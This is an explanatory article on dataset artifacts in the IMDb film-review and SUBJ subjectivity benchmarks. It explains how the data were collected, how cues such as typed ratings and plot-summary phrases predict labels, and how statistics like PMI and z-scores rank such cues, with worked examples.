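# Dataset artifacts in sentiment benchmarks: how ratings, names and phrasing predict labels in the IMDb and subjectivity datasets

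## What sentiment benchmarks measure and what a dataset artifact is

Sentiment analysis is the branch of natural language processing that studies opinions in text, such as whether a customer liked a product or a critic liked a film. Researchers compare programs on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of texts that each have a correct answer, or label. Two such benchmarks are the IMDb dataset of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, and SUBJ, a set of 10,000 sentences labelled subjective or objective. A high score should mean that a program can tell praise from complaint, or opinion from fact. But both datasets also contain words and numbers that go with one label for reasons that have little to do with that ability. A review may end in "4/10", and a sentence may mention "his wife", a phrase more common in plot summaries than in criticism. Such patterns are called dataset artifacts,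 and they make scores harder to interpret.

### The two tasks

Polarity classification means deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. For example, "The jokes fall flat and the ending takes forever" is negative. Pang and Lee (2004), in *A Sentimental Education*, describe this as a choice between "thumbs up" and "thumbs down".

Subjectivity classification is the task of deciding whether a sentence expresses an opinion. "The dialogue is a joy" and "The dialogue is a chore" are both subjective, because the direction of the opinion does not matter. "A retired detective returns to Naples to find her brother" is objective. Pang and Lee wanted to use subjectivity classification to help with polarity classification. Their program discarded the objective sentences in a review and judged polarity from the rest, since plot description can mislead. Their example, "The protagonist tries to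 protect her good name", contains the word "good" but gives no information about the reviewer's opinion.

The polarity of a review is harder to determine than it looks. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan pointed to the sentence "How could anyone sit through this movie?", which contains no obviously negative word. They also found reviews that praise the plot, the actors and the supporting cast but conclude that the film does not work. A program that counts pleasant and unpleasant words should struggle with reviews like these. The task is appealing as a test partly because a good score seems to require some grasp of what the reviewer means.

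### How a benchmark score comes about

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text. In modern systems, training adjusts the program's internal numbers on texts with known labels until its output mostly matches those labels. Researchers then run it on held-out texts, which were not used in training, and report its accuracy, the share of texts it labels correctly. A classifier that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on these new texts.

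Test texts can't reveal every problem, because they usually come from the same source as the training texts. Researchers commonly gather one collection and divide it at random. Pang and colleagues, for instance, cut theirs into three equal parts, trained on two, tested on the third, and averaged the results over the three ways of doing so. Suppose that, through some quirk of the collection, nine in ten texts containing a certain phrase are positive. After a random split, the proportion will be about the same in the training and test texts. A classifier that has learned to rely on the phrase will then be right on most of the test texts that contain it, which raises its score without producing errors that would prompt a closer look. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, makes the general point that a random split carries any correlation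 in a benchmark's training set over to its test set largely intact.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A program can sort them by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules do well on test pictures made the same way, so scores on those pictures can't show which rule a program uses. Distinguishing a program that uses shape from one that uses location requires test pictures with the stars and moons in different positions.

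The same gap can be written as a difference between two error rates. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a fake-news dataset, distinguishes the error rate on the benchmark's own distribution of texts from the error rate on the texts a program will be used on. A held-out score estimates the first, and is a good guide to the second only if the two kinds of text are alike.

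Collecting more texts in the same way does not remove this kind of bias. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows why with a simple model of a biased collector. In the model, a word appears equally often in positive and negative texts, but whenever the collector finds it in a negative text, they discard the text with probability *r* and draw another. Among the remaining texts that contain the word, the positive share is then 1/(2 − *r*). This gives the correct share of one half when *r* is zero, but two thirds when *r* is one half. In the second case, collecting more texts tends to bring the observed share closer to two thirds, not one half.

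### Ten invented reviews

To define the terms, suppose someone has collected these ten reviews from a website and labeled each one using the reviewer's star rating.

| No. | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chase through the market had me gripping the seat. 8/10 | positive |
| 2 | Two hours went by in a moment. 8/10 | positive |
| 3 | I would watch it again tomorrow. 8/10 | positive |
| 4 | A warm, funny film about two sisters. | positive |
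| 5 | Slow to begin with, but the last act is superb. | positive |
| 6 | I looked at my watch every five minutes. 3/10 | negative |
| 7 | The plot makes no sense after the wedding. 3/10 | negative |
| 8 | Dull from start to finish. 3/10 | negative |
| 9 | My brother gave this 8/10, and I cannot imagine why. | negative |
| 10 | How they wasted such a cast is beyond me. | negative |

A **surface cue** is a word, phrase or number that a program can detect without understanding the text, such as "8/10", "superb" or "wedding". Most of the cues that researchers count are **n-grams**, which are sequences of *n* adjacent words. "Superb" is a unigram and "last act" is a bigram. Word boundaries depend on how a program splits the text. "8/10" is one unit if the program splits only at spaces, and three if it also separates the slash.

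**Coverage** is the share of texts in a dataset that contain a cue. "8/10" occurs in reviews 1, 2, 3 and 9, so its coverage is 40%. **Purity** is the share of texts containing the cue that have the cue's most common label. Three of the four reviews with "8/10" are positive, so its purity is 75%. Review 9 is a **counter-example**, a text that contains the cue but has a label other than the cue's most common one. "3/10" has a coverage of 30%, a purity of 100% and no counter-examples.

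These figures depend on how one defines the cue. If the cue is "ends in 8/10" rather than "contains 8/10", review 9 drops out, coverage falls to 30% and purity rises to 100%. Half of the ten reviews are positive, so a cue unrelated to the label should have a purity of around 50%, and only the excess over that is informative. The word "wedding" has a purity of 100%, but it appears in only one review, which is too little evidence that it predicts the label.

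Other papers name or define coverage and purity differently. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022), in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, report coverage as a raw "count" and purity as "% majority". Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, keep the term "coverage" but call purity "productivity". Their task is a choice between two candidate statements, so they count only the items where the cue appears in only one candidate. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, call purity "precision" and compute coverage within one label, so "8/10" covers three of the five positive reviews, or 60%, rather than 40% of the whole set.

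An **artifact** is a surface cue that predicts the label because of how the dataset was made, not because of the task the dataset is meant to test. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines artifacts using two distributions, the one the training texts come from and an ideal one that represents the task researchers want a program to learn. A feature is an artifact if it correlates with the label in the training distribution but not in the ideal one. Nobody can draw texts from the ideal distribution, so applying the definition always takes some judgment about what the task is.

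Whether a rating counts as an artifact depends on that judgment. "8/10" expresses the reviewer's verdict, and it is an excellent thing to look for if the goal is only to sort reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues count it as an artifact because they take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text, presumably text that does not state the answer outright. In the ten reviews, the rating is nearly a copy of the label, since the reviewer who wrote it also gave the star rating that the label came from. The word "superb" also predicts the label, but it does so because people use it to praise films, so it is not an artifact on this definition, though some researchers would call that correlation spurious as well.

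Every label in a dataset can be correct even when the dataset contains an artifact. Review 1, for example, is positive and is correctly labeled. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examines the patterns that paid writers' habits left in datasets of sentence pairs. It locates the problem in the sample as a whole, which contains too many examples of one kind and too few of another, so checking labels one at a time will never find it.

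A **shortcut** is a rule based on a surface cue that a trained model actually uses. One possible rule for the ten reviews is to answer "positive" on seeing "8/10", "negative" on seeing "3/10", and guess at random otherwise. This rule correctly labels six of the seven reviews with ratings and, on average, half of the other three, for an expected score of 7.5 out of 10 without using anything else in the reviews. Friedman and colleagues apply "shortcut" to patterns they find in the data, whereas Geirhos and colleagues call such a pattern a "shortcut opportunity" and keep "shortcut" for the rule a model has learned. The distinction is useful because a dataset can contain a shortcut opportunity that a given model does not use.

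### Two kinds of classifier

A bag-of-words classifier treats a text as a list of its words, with or without their counts, and ignores their order. Pang and colleagues also tried bigrams, such as "really stinks". In the linear version, training gives each word one weight. To classify a review, the program adds up the weights of its words and a constant, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. Trained on the ten reviews, it would probably give "8/10" a positive weight and "3/10" a negative one, and anybody could read those weights directly. A fine-tuned language model is a neural network trained in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of unlabelled text. In fine-tuning, it is trained further on labelled examples of one task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model that uses the context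 on both sides of a word and needs only one extra output layer for a new task. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) repeated BERT's pretraining with better-chosen settings. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on millions of web pages and predicts each word from the words before it. All three models can take word order and context into account, so they could in principle classify review 9 correctly. However, each has millions of weights, and no single weight shows how "8/10" affects its prediction. Much larger models have since superseded all three.

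### Correlation, use and failure

People who say that a benchmark "has artifacts" may have any of three claims in mind:

- The cue correlates with the label in the dataset.
- A trained model uses the cue.
- The model fails when the cue is absent or misleading.

Showing that a cue correlates with the label requires different evidence from showing that a model exploits it. Correlation is a property of the dataset, so counting is enough to establish it. But because counting does not involve a model, it cannot show whether a model exploits the cue, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues note. For example, a fine-tuned model may rely on the prose of reviews 1, 2 and 3 and may give the rating little weight.

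To show that a model uses a cue, one has to look at how the model behaves. Ravuru and Srivastava start with counter-examples, which are texts that contain a cue but whose true label is not the cue's usual one. They check whether the model gives the cue's usual label to these texts more often than to texts without the cue. They treat this only as a screening step, because a model that labels review 9 "positive" may have relied on "8/10", or may just have missed the complaint in "I cannot imagine why". Their next step is therefore an intervention, in which they edit out the cue, keep the meaning, and measure how far the model's probability for the cue's usual label falls. If the edit changes the predicted label, the result is a **flip**. Flips are easy to count but can miss large effects, since a model's probability of "positive" could drop from 99% to 60% without changing the label. Ravuru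 and Srivastava acknowledge that the edits are imperfect too, because removing a cue from a text tends to change something else about it.

To measure failure, researchers check a model's accuracy on texts where the cue doesn't help or suggests the wrong label. Friedman and colleagues divide the held-out texts that contain a cue into supporting examples and counter-examples, and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. Another approach is to test the model on a dataset from a different source, where the cue is rare or unrelated to the label. A drop in accuracy there is harder to interpret, because the new dataset differs in many other ways. For example, it may contain far fewer positive texts, which can hurt a classifier tuned to equal numbers of positive and negative texts, even if no cue is involved. To correct for this, Verma resamples the new test set to match the old mix of labels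 before comparing scores.

These claims are easy to conflate. Gururangan and colleagues drew three similar conclusions: many datasets contain annotation artifacts, trained models use them, and the artifacts inflate the models' scores. They called the third a corollary of the first two, but it follows only if the model would have misclassified the texts in question without the cue. A model might rely on "8/10" in review 2 and still answer "positive" from "Two hours went by in a moment" once the rating is removed. Although that model uses the rating when it is there, the rating doesn't raise its score on that review.

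## How the IMDb and subjectivity datasets were collected

Artifacts arise from how people collect, label and filter a dataset, so the first evidence to consult is the papers that describe those steps. For film reviews, these start with a 2002 paper on a much smaller collection, published nine years before the IMDb paper. The 2002 paper reports deleting the reviewers' ratings from the text, but the IMDb paper describes no such step.

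### The newsgroup reviews

Pang and colleagues avoided labeling film reviews by hand by using the ratings reviewers had already given. They took the reviews from an archive of rec.arts.movies.reviews, an internet discussion group whose members often rated films with stars or a number. A program extracted each rating and converted it to positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used only the positive and negative reviews. They skipped reviews with other forms of rating because those varied too much for a program to read.

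*Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposes a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets and, in a worked example, gives the cut-offs used to label these reviews. On a five-star scale, four or more stars meant positive and two or fewer meant negative. On a four-star scale, three or more meant positive and one or fewer meant negative. The program occasionally missed a half star, which affected some of the negative labels, presumably because it could read one and a half stars out of four as one.

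To keep a few prolific members of the group from dominating the data, Pang and colleagues accepted fewer than 20 reviews per author for each label. That left 1,301 positive and 752 negative reviews by 144 people, from which the researchers drew 700 of each label at random for their experiments. The cap limits the influence of any one writer's habits, but it does not keep a writer's reviews together when researchers split the data into training and test sets. With an average of 14 reviews per person, a classifier would often have trained on other reviews by the person who wrote a test review.

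The researchers also removed the ratings. Their program searched for text such as a row of asterisks followed by "out of" and another row, used the rating it found as the label, and then deleted that text.

The first round of deletion missed some ratings that reviewers had repeated within a review, and the team removed these in later versions. *Thumbs Up? Sentiment Classification Like it's 2002* (2023), a blog post that re-examines the data, reproduces a review of *Flight of the Intruder* from the raw archive in which the rating appears twice. The reviewer ends the opening summary with "Rating: low 0", then repeats the verdict in the last line and explains that the scale runs from −4 to +4. A program that searched for stars would miss both ratings, and one that stopped at the first match would leave the second in place.

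The same blog post prints the change log for version 1.1 of the data. The team dropped 14 reviews that were incomplete or not in English, and switched the labels of 11 others after a reader, whom the log calls Nathan, went through them. In several cases Nathan's judgement overruled the reviewer's own rating. One review with one and a half stars became positive because it "reads positive", and a three-star review of Woody Allen's *Celebrity* became negative. The blogger read the *Celebrity* review too, found it favourable, and considers the new label a mistake. Only 11 of nearly 1,400 reviews switched labels, so the label still almost always follows the reviewer's rating. But these cases show that a review's text can suggest a different label from its rating, and that two readers may then disagree about which label is right.

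By 2004 the collection had grown to 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews by 312 authors, with at most 20 reviews per author for each label. Pang and Lee used this version to test their subjectivity filter, and it became a common benchmark.

### From shared films to separate films

Another weakness of the newsgroup data was that reviews of the same film often had the same label, since people tend to agree about films. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) measured this in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* before they introduced IMDb. They looked up the film behind each of the 2,000 reviews and found that 1,299 reviews shared their film with at least one other. Of the 406 films with more than one review, 249 (61%) had the same label on every review. If labels were coin tosses, two reviews of a film would agree half the time and larger groups less often, so chance cannot easily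 explain the 61%.

This matters when the data is split at random. In Pang and Lee's published ten-fold split, about half of the reviews in each test fold matched a training review in both film and label. A classifier could therefore score better by learning that a certain character's name goes with "negative". Maas and colleagues called such correlations natural in this kind of collection, but warned that they could substantially affect scores on a dataset this small.

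The *Large Movie Review Dataset* contains 50,000 labelled reviews from IMDb, 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews overall. IMDb users score films from 1 to 10. Reviews with a score of 7 or more count as positive, those with 4 or less count as negative, and those with a 5 or 6 are left out of the labelled data. Stanford University's page for the dataset describes the reviews as "highly polar", although only two of the ten scores are missing and a 7 can be fairly mild praise. The dataset also includes 50,000 unlabelled reviews, with scores of every kind, for methods that learn from raw text.

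The collection also has no more than 30 reviews of any film, because reviews of the same film tend to have correlated ratings. No film appears in both the training and the test set, so a classifier should gain nothing significant from memorising words unique to a film. Both reasons come from *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the README file that accompanies the data. With at most 30 reviews per film, each half of the labelled data must cover at least 834 films.

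| | Newsgroup reviews, 2004 version | IMDb, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled reviews | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Positive | at least 4 of 5 stars, or 3 of 4 | at least 7 of 10 |
| Negative | at most 2 of 5 stars, or 1 of 4 | at most 4 of 10 |
| Limit per author | 20 for each label | none described |
| Limit per film | none described | 30 |
| Same film in training and test sets | often | never |
| Ratings in the text | deleted, with some early misses | no deletion described |

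### What the safeguards in IMDb block and what they leave

The IMDb dataset puts all reviews of a film in either the training set or the test set, which removes most of the benefit of memorising words specific to that film. Suppose thirty people review a bad thriller whose villain is called Mordaunt. A random split would put some of the reviews in the training set and others in the test set, so a classifier could learn from the first group that "Mordaunt" is a bad sign and use that to label the second. In IMDb, if all thirty are in the training set, the classifier may well learn the association, but there are no test reviews of that film where it would help. If all thirty are in the test set, the classifier has had no chance to learn the association from other reviews of the film.

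The limit of 30 reviews per film keeps a few dozen blockbusters, and the vocabulary specific to them, from dominating the training set. The limit alone would not prevent leakage, because a random split could still put one review of a film in the training set and another in the test set.

Neither rule stops a person's name from predicting the label in both the training and test sets. If a director makes ten films that nearly everyone dislikes, and six fall in the training set and four in the test set, up to 180 training reviews and 120 test reviews could mention the director's name, nearly all of them negative. This can happen even though no film exceeds the review limit or appears in both sets. The same is true of actors, studios, and characters who return in sequels. It is also true of some titles, because the split separates the films under review but not the films that reviewers mention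 for comparison. Someone reviewing a test film might call it the worst thing since a notorious flop whose own reviews are all in the training set.

A classifier's design partly determines how much it can use such names. Maas and colleagues limited their own models to the 5,000 most frequent words and symbols, after removing the 50 most common. This limit would have excluded most surnames. A model with a larger vocabulary, or one that builds rare words from fragments, can use rarer names.

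The same reviewer can also appear in both the training and test sets. Maas and colleagues put different films in each set, but they do not describe a limit on reviews per author like the one Pang and colleagues used. A prolific user who pans almost everything and always signs off with the same phrase could have reviews in both sets. Neither the paper nor the README indicates how common such users are, so this gap in the safeguards is not evidence that such phrases predict labels in the dataset.

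Excluding reviews with middling scores of 5 and 6 leaves fewer ambivalent reviews and makes the labels easier to defend. Balancing the labels means that a program that always answers "positive" is right only half the time. But balancing them over the whole dataset doesn't balance them among the reviews that contain a given word, so a phrase can have a purity of 95% even in a perfectly balanced dataset.

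The rating is the cue that none of these rules removes. As in the ten invented reviews, a reviewer's own "4/10" nearly duplicates the label. Because "4/10" means the same thing for every film, separating films and limiting the number of reviews per film don't help. Neither does balancing the labels or removing 5s and 6s.

Deleting the ratings from the review text would have helped, at least in part, but Maas and colleagues don't describe doing so in their paper or README. The difference from 2002 may come from how the labels were obtained. Pang and colleagues had to find the rating in the prose to get a label, so they knew where it was. IMDb stores each user's score separately from the review, so labels can be collected without searching the text. Maas and colleagues also didn't set out to isolate sentiment in ordinary prose from other signs of it. They kept exclamation marks and typed smiley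 faces in their vocabulary because these indicate sentiment, and they might have seen ratings the same way.

Every file name in the IMDb dataset includes the review's star score. For example, "200_8.txt" in the folder of positive test reviews is review number 200, with a score of 8. Researchers can compare this score with the numbers in the review to find out how often reviewers wrote their score in the text. In normal use, a classifier receives only the text, so the file name leaks nothing.

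We cannot tell from the published accuracies how much keeping the films in the training and test sets separate lowered scores. Maas and colleagues ran a support vector machine, a linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training texts, on word lists from both collections. It scored 85.45% on the newsgroup reviews and 87.80% on IMDb. The stricter split should make IMDb harder, but IMDb also has about 14 times as many training reviews, its reviewers write differently, and some of them state their ratings in the text. Because all of these changed together, the gain of about two points is consistent with film memorisation having a large effect in the older data or hardly any.

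### SUBJ and the filter it was made for

Pang and Lee built SUBJ to train the filter that strips plot description from reviews. In *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (2003), Turney and Littman had observed that favourable reviews often describe scenes in negative words. A glowing review of a war film, for example, will contain plenty of death and misery. They suggested filtering out the objective sentences first.

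Training such a filter requires sentences labeled as subjective or objective. The sentences in Pang and Lee's 2,000 reviews had no such labels, and earlier researchers had reported that collections of clearly subjective or objective sentences were very hard to obtain. Pang and Lee therefore labeled sentences by their source. For the subjective class, they took 5,000 snippets from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects critics' reviews and quotes a line or so from each, such as "bold, imaginative, and impossible to resist". For the objective class, they took 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on IMDb.

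Pang and Lee kept only snippets and sentences that were at least ten words long and concerned a film released after 2001. All 2,000 newsgroup reviews date from before 2002, so the subjectivity classifier could not have learned anything about the films on which Pang and Lee would later test it. Maas and colleagues took the same precaution within IMDb, but the date filter separates films only between SUBJ and the newsgroup reviews, not within SUBJ. Pang and Lee describe no rule for keeping sentences about one film together when someone splits SUBJ into training and test parts, and Maas and colleagues divided its 10,000 sentences at random for their own experiments. The length filter sets a minimum for both classes but does not match them in vocabulary, grammar or topic.

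Sentences in the subjectivity dataset were labeled by their source, not by annotators. Those from Rotten Tomatoes were labeled "subjective", and those from IMDb plot summaries were labeled "objective". Pang and Lee called the corpus "automatically-labeled" and the plot sentences "(mostly) objective", but did not estimate how many exceptions there were. A plot summary might include an opinion, such as "a hilarious chain of misunderstandings", and a critic's snippet might only describe the premise.

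Besides causing occasional wrong labels, the choice of sources makes the two classes differ in more than whether they express an opinion. Pang and Lee noted that Rotten Tomatoes tends to take its snippets from the ends of reviews, where critics give their verdicts. The subjective class is therefore a sample of critics' quotable conclusions, while the objective class is a sample of plot summaries. The two kinds of writing have different authors, purposes and subjects. Critics write about a film, its director and its audience, while a summary might describe a detective, a brother and a wedding. Any word typical of one kind of writing can predict the label, even if it has nothing to do with opinion. Friedman and colleagues later traced phrases such as "his wife" to this difference.

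A hand-labelled dataset avoids this problem. *Basic tasks of sentiment analysis* (2017) uses SUBJ alongside the MPQA corpus, which consists of about 9,700 sentences from 535 news articles. Annotators marked 55% of the sentences as subjective and the rest as objective. Since both labels occur in news articles, a classifier can't predict the label just by recognising news prose. Annotators have their own habits and sometimes disagree, but each label does record a person's judgement of the sentence.

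The contrast between critics and plot summaries suited Pang and Lee's purpose. They trained a subjectivity detector on SUBJ and used it to shorten the newsgroup reviews before classifying their polarity. When both the detector and the polarity classifier used Naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each word as independent evidence, accuracy rose from 82.8% on the full reviews to 86.4% on the shortened ones, a statistically significant gain. With a support vector machine as the polarity classifier, accuracy went from 87.15% to 86.4%, which was not a significant change. The shortened reviews kept about 60% of the original words, so even with the support vector machine, the filter removed about 40% of the text with little or no loss of accuracy.

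Pang and Lee also classified reviews using only the discarded sentences. Accuracy dropped to 71% with Naive Bayes and 67% with the support vector machine, so the filter had evidently removed the less informative part of each review. But the discarded sentences were not all neutral, since guessing would give 50%. Either some of them expressed opinions, or the plots themselves were related to how the film was received.

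These results are evidence that the filter was useful, but not that it recognised subjectivity. On SUBJ itself, the Naive Bayes detector reached 92% accuracy and the support vector machine 90%, but those scores measure how well each separates Rotten Tomatoes text from plot summaries. Pang and Lee noted that they could not measure the detectors' accuracy on sentences from actual reviews, because those sentences had no subjectivity labels. They used the improvement in polarity classification as an indirect test.

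Pang and Lee judged a refinement of the filter in the same indirect way. Neighbouring sentences in a review often belong together, so they tried labelling all of a review's sentences at once. The program chose the labels that minimised the sum of the detector's evidence against each chosen label and a penalty for each pair of nearby sentences with different labels. They could not use SUBJ to set the size of the penalties, because its sentences come from different texts and have no neighbours, so they used the performance of the polarity classifier. The refinement produced more informative extracts, but the gain was statistically significant only when the detector was a support vector machine.

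In film reviews, a phrase such as "his wife" is a useful cue because a sentence containing it is probably about the plot, and the filter should probably drop it. The detector may have learned to tell plot from criticism rather than fact from opinion, but in a film review the two distinctions mostly coincide. A detector that relies on the difference between stories and criticism could mistake an opinion in a newspaper column, such as "His wife deserves a better lawyer", for a fact. It could also mistake a fact in a review, such as "The film runs for 94 minutes", for an opinion.

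Subjectivity may not be quite the right property to detect, even for filtering reviews. In *Sentiment Relevance*, Scheible and Schütze (2013) proposed detecting instead whether part of a text is relevant to the sentiment a system is trying to identify. Their experiments indicated that the two properties are related but distinct.

Researchers soon used SUBJ without the filter. Maas and colleagues made it a separate test in 2011. They described the task as telling the writer's opinions from "purely facts", a stronger phrase than Pang and Lee's "(mostly) objective". *Language-Independent Sentiment Analysis Using Subjectivity and Positional Information* (2019) says the dataset gave rise to subjectivity classification as a new task, though still as a step towards polarity. *The Skipped Beat* (2023), an evaluation of large language models in 64 languages, includes SUBJ among its subjectivity tests,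 with 8,100 sentences for training, 900 for development and 1,000 for testing.

Later descriptions of the labels differ. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) describes them fairly accurately, with snippets "considered as subjective" and plot sentences "considered as objective". *Subjective vs Objective*, a copy of the dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face, has a two-sentence description, which says that each sentence in the dataset comes "with an annotation" but not that the annotation stands for the website the sentence came from.

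## How counting finds n-grams associated with a label

The way researchers collected IMDb and SUBJ suggests where artifacts might be, such as in ratings that reviewers typed or in the vocabulary of plot summaries. Counting shows which words and phrases actually go with which label. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the n-grams in the training texts, usually the unigrams and bigrams.
2. For each n-gram, count how many texts of each label contain it.
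3. Smooth the counts by adding a constant to each, so that an n-gram seen once or twice doesn't get an extreme score.
4. Turn the counts into a score for how strongly the n-gram goes with a label.
5. Rank the n-grams by score.
6. Inspect the top of the list, and some of the texts behind it, and judge which n-grams express what the task is about.

In the last step, a person has to separate words of praise, such as "superb", from near copies of the label, such as "8/10", because both may rank high and the counts don't distinguish them.

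### Choices that change the list

In *Baselines and Bigrams*, Wang and Manning (2012) used a dataset's own tokenization when it had one. Otherwise, they split the text at spaces for unigrams and kept only letters for bigrams, so the bigrams from those datasets cannot include "10 stars".

Researchers also often delete very common words before counting. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) advise against this in *Fightin' Words*, a study of how Democrats and Republicans speak in the US Senate. They point out that "her" is a political word in speeches about abortion. In SUBJ, deleting common words could remove the "his" from "his wife".

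When a text repeats a word, we can count every appearance or only one. Gardner and colleagues counted every appearance when they analysed SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words seldom repeat within one sentence, so the choice probably matters little there. It matters more in IMDb, where reviews average 231 words, because repeated uses of "boring" by one reviewer are not independent pieces of evidence. Wang and Manning got the best results by counting each n-gram at most once per text, which raised accuracy by about one percentage point on longer texts.

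The smoothing constant varies widely between papers. Friedman and colleagues add 1 to each count. Gururangan and colleagues add 100, to bring out the words that discriminate most strongly between labels. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), which looks for artifacts in sentence pairs about patients, adds 50 and also drops words that occur fewer than five times. A word that appears in one positive text and no negative ones has a purity of 100% without smoothing, 67% after adding 1 to both counts, and 50.2% after adding 100. Monroe and colleagues interpret the constant as prior information, as if one had already seen some texts in which the word favoured neither side. The researcher chooses how many such texts to assume.

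### The formulas

Here, *w* is an n-gram and *y* is a label. *p*(*y*) is the share of all texts that have label *y*, which is one half for each label in IMDb and SUBJ. *p*(*y* | *w*) is the share of texts containing *w* that have label *y*. The purity of *w* is this share for the label that is more common among those texts.

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares the two shares:

PMI(*w*, *y*) = log₂ [ *p*(*y* | *w*) / *p*(*y*) ]

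With base-2 logarithms, PMI is measured in bits. It is zero when *w* and *y* are independent, and with two equally common labels it can't exceed 1 bit, which corresponds to a purity of 100%. Lecture slides from the University of Windsor (2024) give an equivalent form, the logarithm of the ratio of the observed count to the count expected by chance. In a balanced dataset *p*(*y*) is the same for every n-gram, so, as Gardner and colleagues note, ranking by PMI is the same as ranking by purity.

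Mutual information also takes into account the texts that lack the n-gram. Let *c* be 1 if a text contains *w* and 0 if it doesn't. Then

I(*w*) = Σ *p*(*y*, *c*) log₂ [ *p*(*y*, *c*) / ( *p*(*y*) *p*(*c*) ) ]

where the sum runs over both values of *c* and every label. *p*(*c*) is the share of texts with that value of *c*, and *p*(*y*, *c*) is the share that have both that value and label *y*. Stanford NLP's *Mutual information*, a textbook page, describes the result as how much knowing whether a term is present or absent helps in choosing the right class. Some papers call PMI "mutual information" as well, although PMI concerns only one combination of *y* and *c*.

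Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, used a compromise called local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by the share of the data in which *w* and *y* occur together. If one counts texts, this equals one term of the sum above. They chose it because ranking by *p*(*y* | *w*) alone favours rare n-grams.

The z-score of Gardner and colleagues measures how surprising an n-gram's purity would be if the n-gram were unrelated to the label:

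z = ( *p̂* − *p*₀ ) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

Here *p̂* is the observed value of *p*(*y* | *w*), *n* is the number of times *w* occurs, and *p*₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for three. The denominator is the standard deviation that *p̂* would have if each label were an independent random draw. With two labels the formula simplifies to (2*p̂* − 1)√*n*, so the score rises with both purity and frequency. Their biased collector discards some of the negative texts that contain a word. The test checks whether the data are compatible with a collector who discards nothing.

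The naive Bayes log-count ratio of Wang and Manning compares positive with negative texts directly:

LCR(*w*) = log [ ( *a* / *A* ) / ( *b* / *B* ) ]

In this formula, *a* is the number of positive texts that contain *w*, plus a smoothing constant α, and *b* is the same for negative texts. Wang and Manning set α to 1. *A* and *B* are the sums of *a* and *b* over all n-grams. A positive value means that *w* is associated with the positive label. Naive Bayes is a linear classifier that uses these ratios as its weights. Its constant term depends on the balance of labels and is zero in IMDb and SUBJ.

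### A worked example

The appendix to Friedman and colleagues' paper lists groups of phrases from IMDb reviews and, for each group, the number of positive and negative training reviews that contain at least one of its phrases. One group begins "10/10, 8/10, 7/10" and occurs in 481 positive and 5 negative reviews. Nearly all its phrases are ratings, but it also includes "highly recommended". Another group begins "so bad, waste your time, not funny" and occurs in 1,562 positive and 5,448 negative reviews. The scores below are calculated by treating each group as one cue and assuming 12,500 training reviews of each label. The log-count ratio is calculated using natural logarithms and the further assumption that *A* equals *B*.

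| | "10/10, 8/10 ..." | "so bad, waste your time ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 481 | 1,562 |
| Negative reviews | 5 | 5,448 |
| Coverage | 1.9% | 28.0% |
| Purity | 99.0% | 77.7% |
| PMI with the more common label | 0.99 bits | 0.64 bits |
| z-score | 21.6 | 46.4 |
| Mutual information | 0.018 bits | 0.090 bits |
| Local mutual information | 0.019 bits | 0.139 bits |
| Log-count ratio | +4.39 | −1.25 |

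By chance, 243 of the 486 reviews with a phrase from the first group would be positive. The actual number is 481, which is 1.98 times as many, so the PMI is the base-2 logarithm of 1.98, or 0.99. For the complaints, the ratio is 5,448 to 3,505, or 1.55, so the PMI is 0.64.

The z-score of the ratings is (2 × 0.990 − 1) × √486, or 21.6. The complaints lean less strongly toward one label, but they appear in 7,010 reviews, so their z-score is higher, at (2 × 0.777 − 1) × √7,010, or 46.4.

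Mutual information measures how much, on average, knowing whether a review contains a phrase from a given group reduces uncertainty about its label. Before anyone reads the review, the two labels are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Finding a phrase from the ratings group lowers it to 0.08 bits, but only 1.9% of reviews contain one. In the other 98.1%, the absence of such a phrase leaves 0.9997 bits. The average is 0.982 bits, a reduction of 0.018. For the complaints group, the uncertainty is 0.77 bits when a phrase is present and 0.97 when none is. Because 28% of reviews contain one, the average falls further, to 0.910 bits, a reduction of 0.090.

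The ratings rank first by PMI, and the complaints rank first by the z-score and by mutual information. Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. PMI is the better guide to how reliably a cue predicts the label of a review that contains it. Mutual information measures how much the cue helps predict labels across the whole dataset, and the z-score measures how confident one can be that the cue's lean toward a label is not due to chance.

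The log-count ratio gives the same ranking as PMI. If each group were a single feature in naive Bayes, one "10/10" would outweigh three phrases such as "waste your time". Monroe and colleagues correct a closely related ratio for sampling error by dividing it by its estimated standard error, roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). With this correction, the ratios here become about 11 and −44, so the complaints rank first in absolute value.

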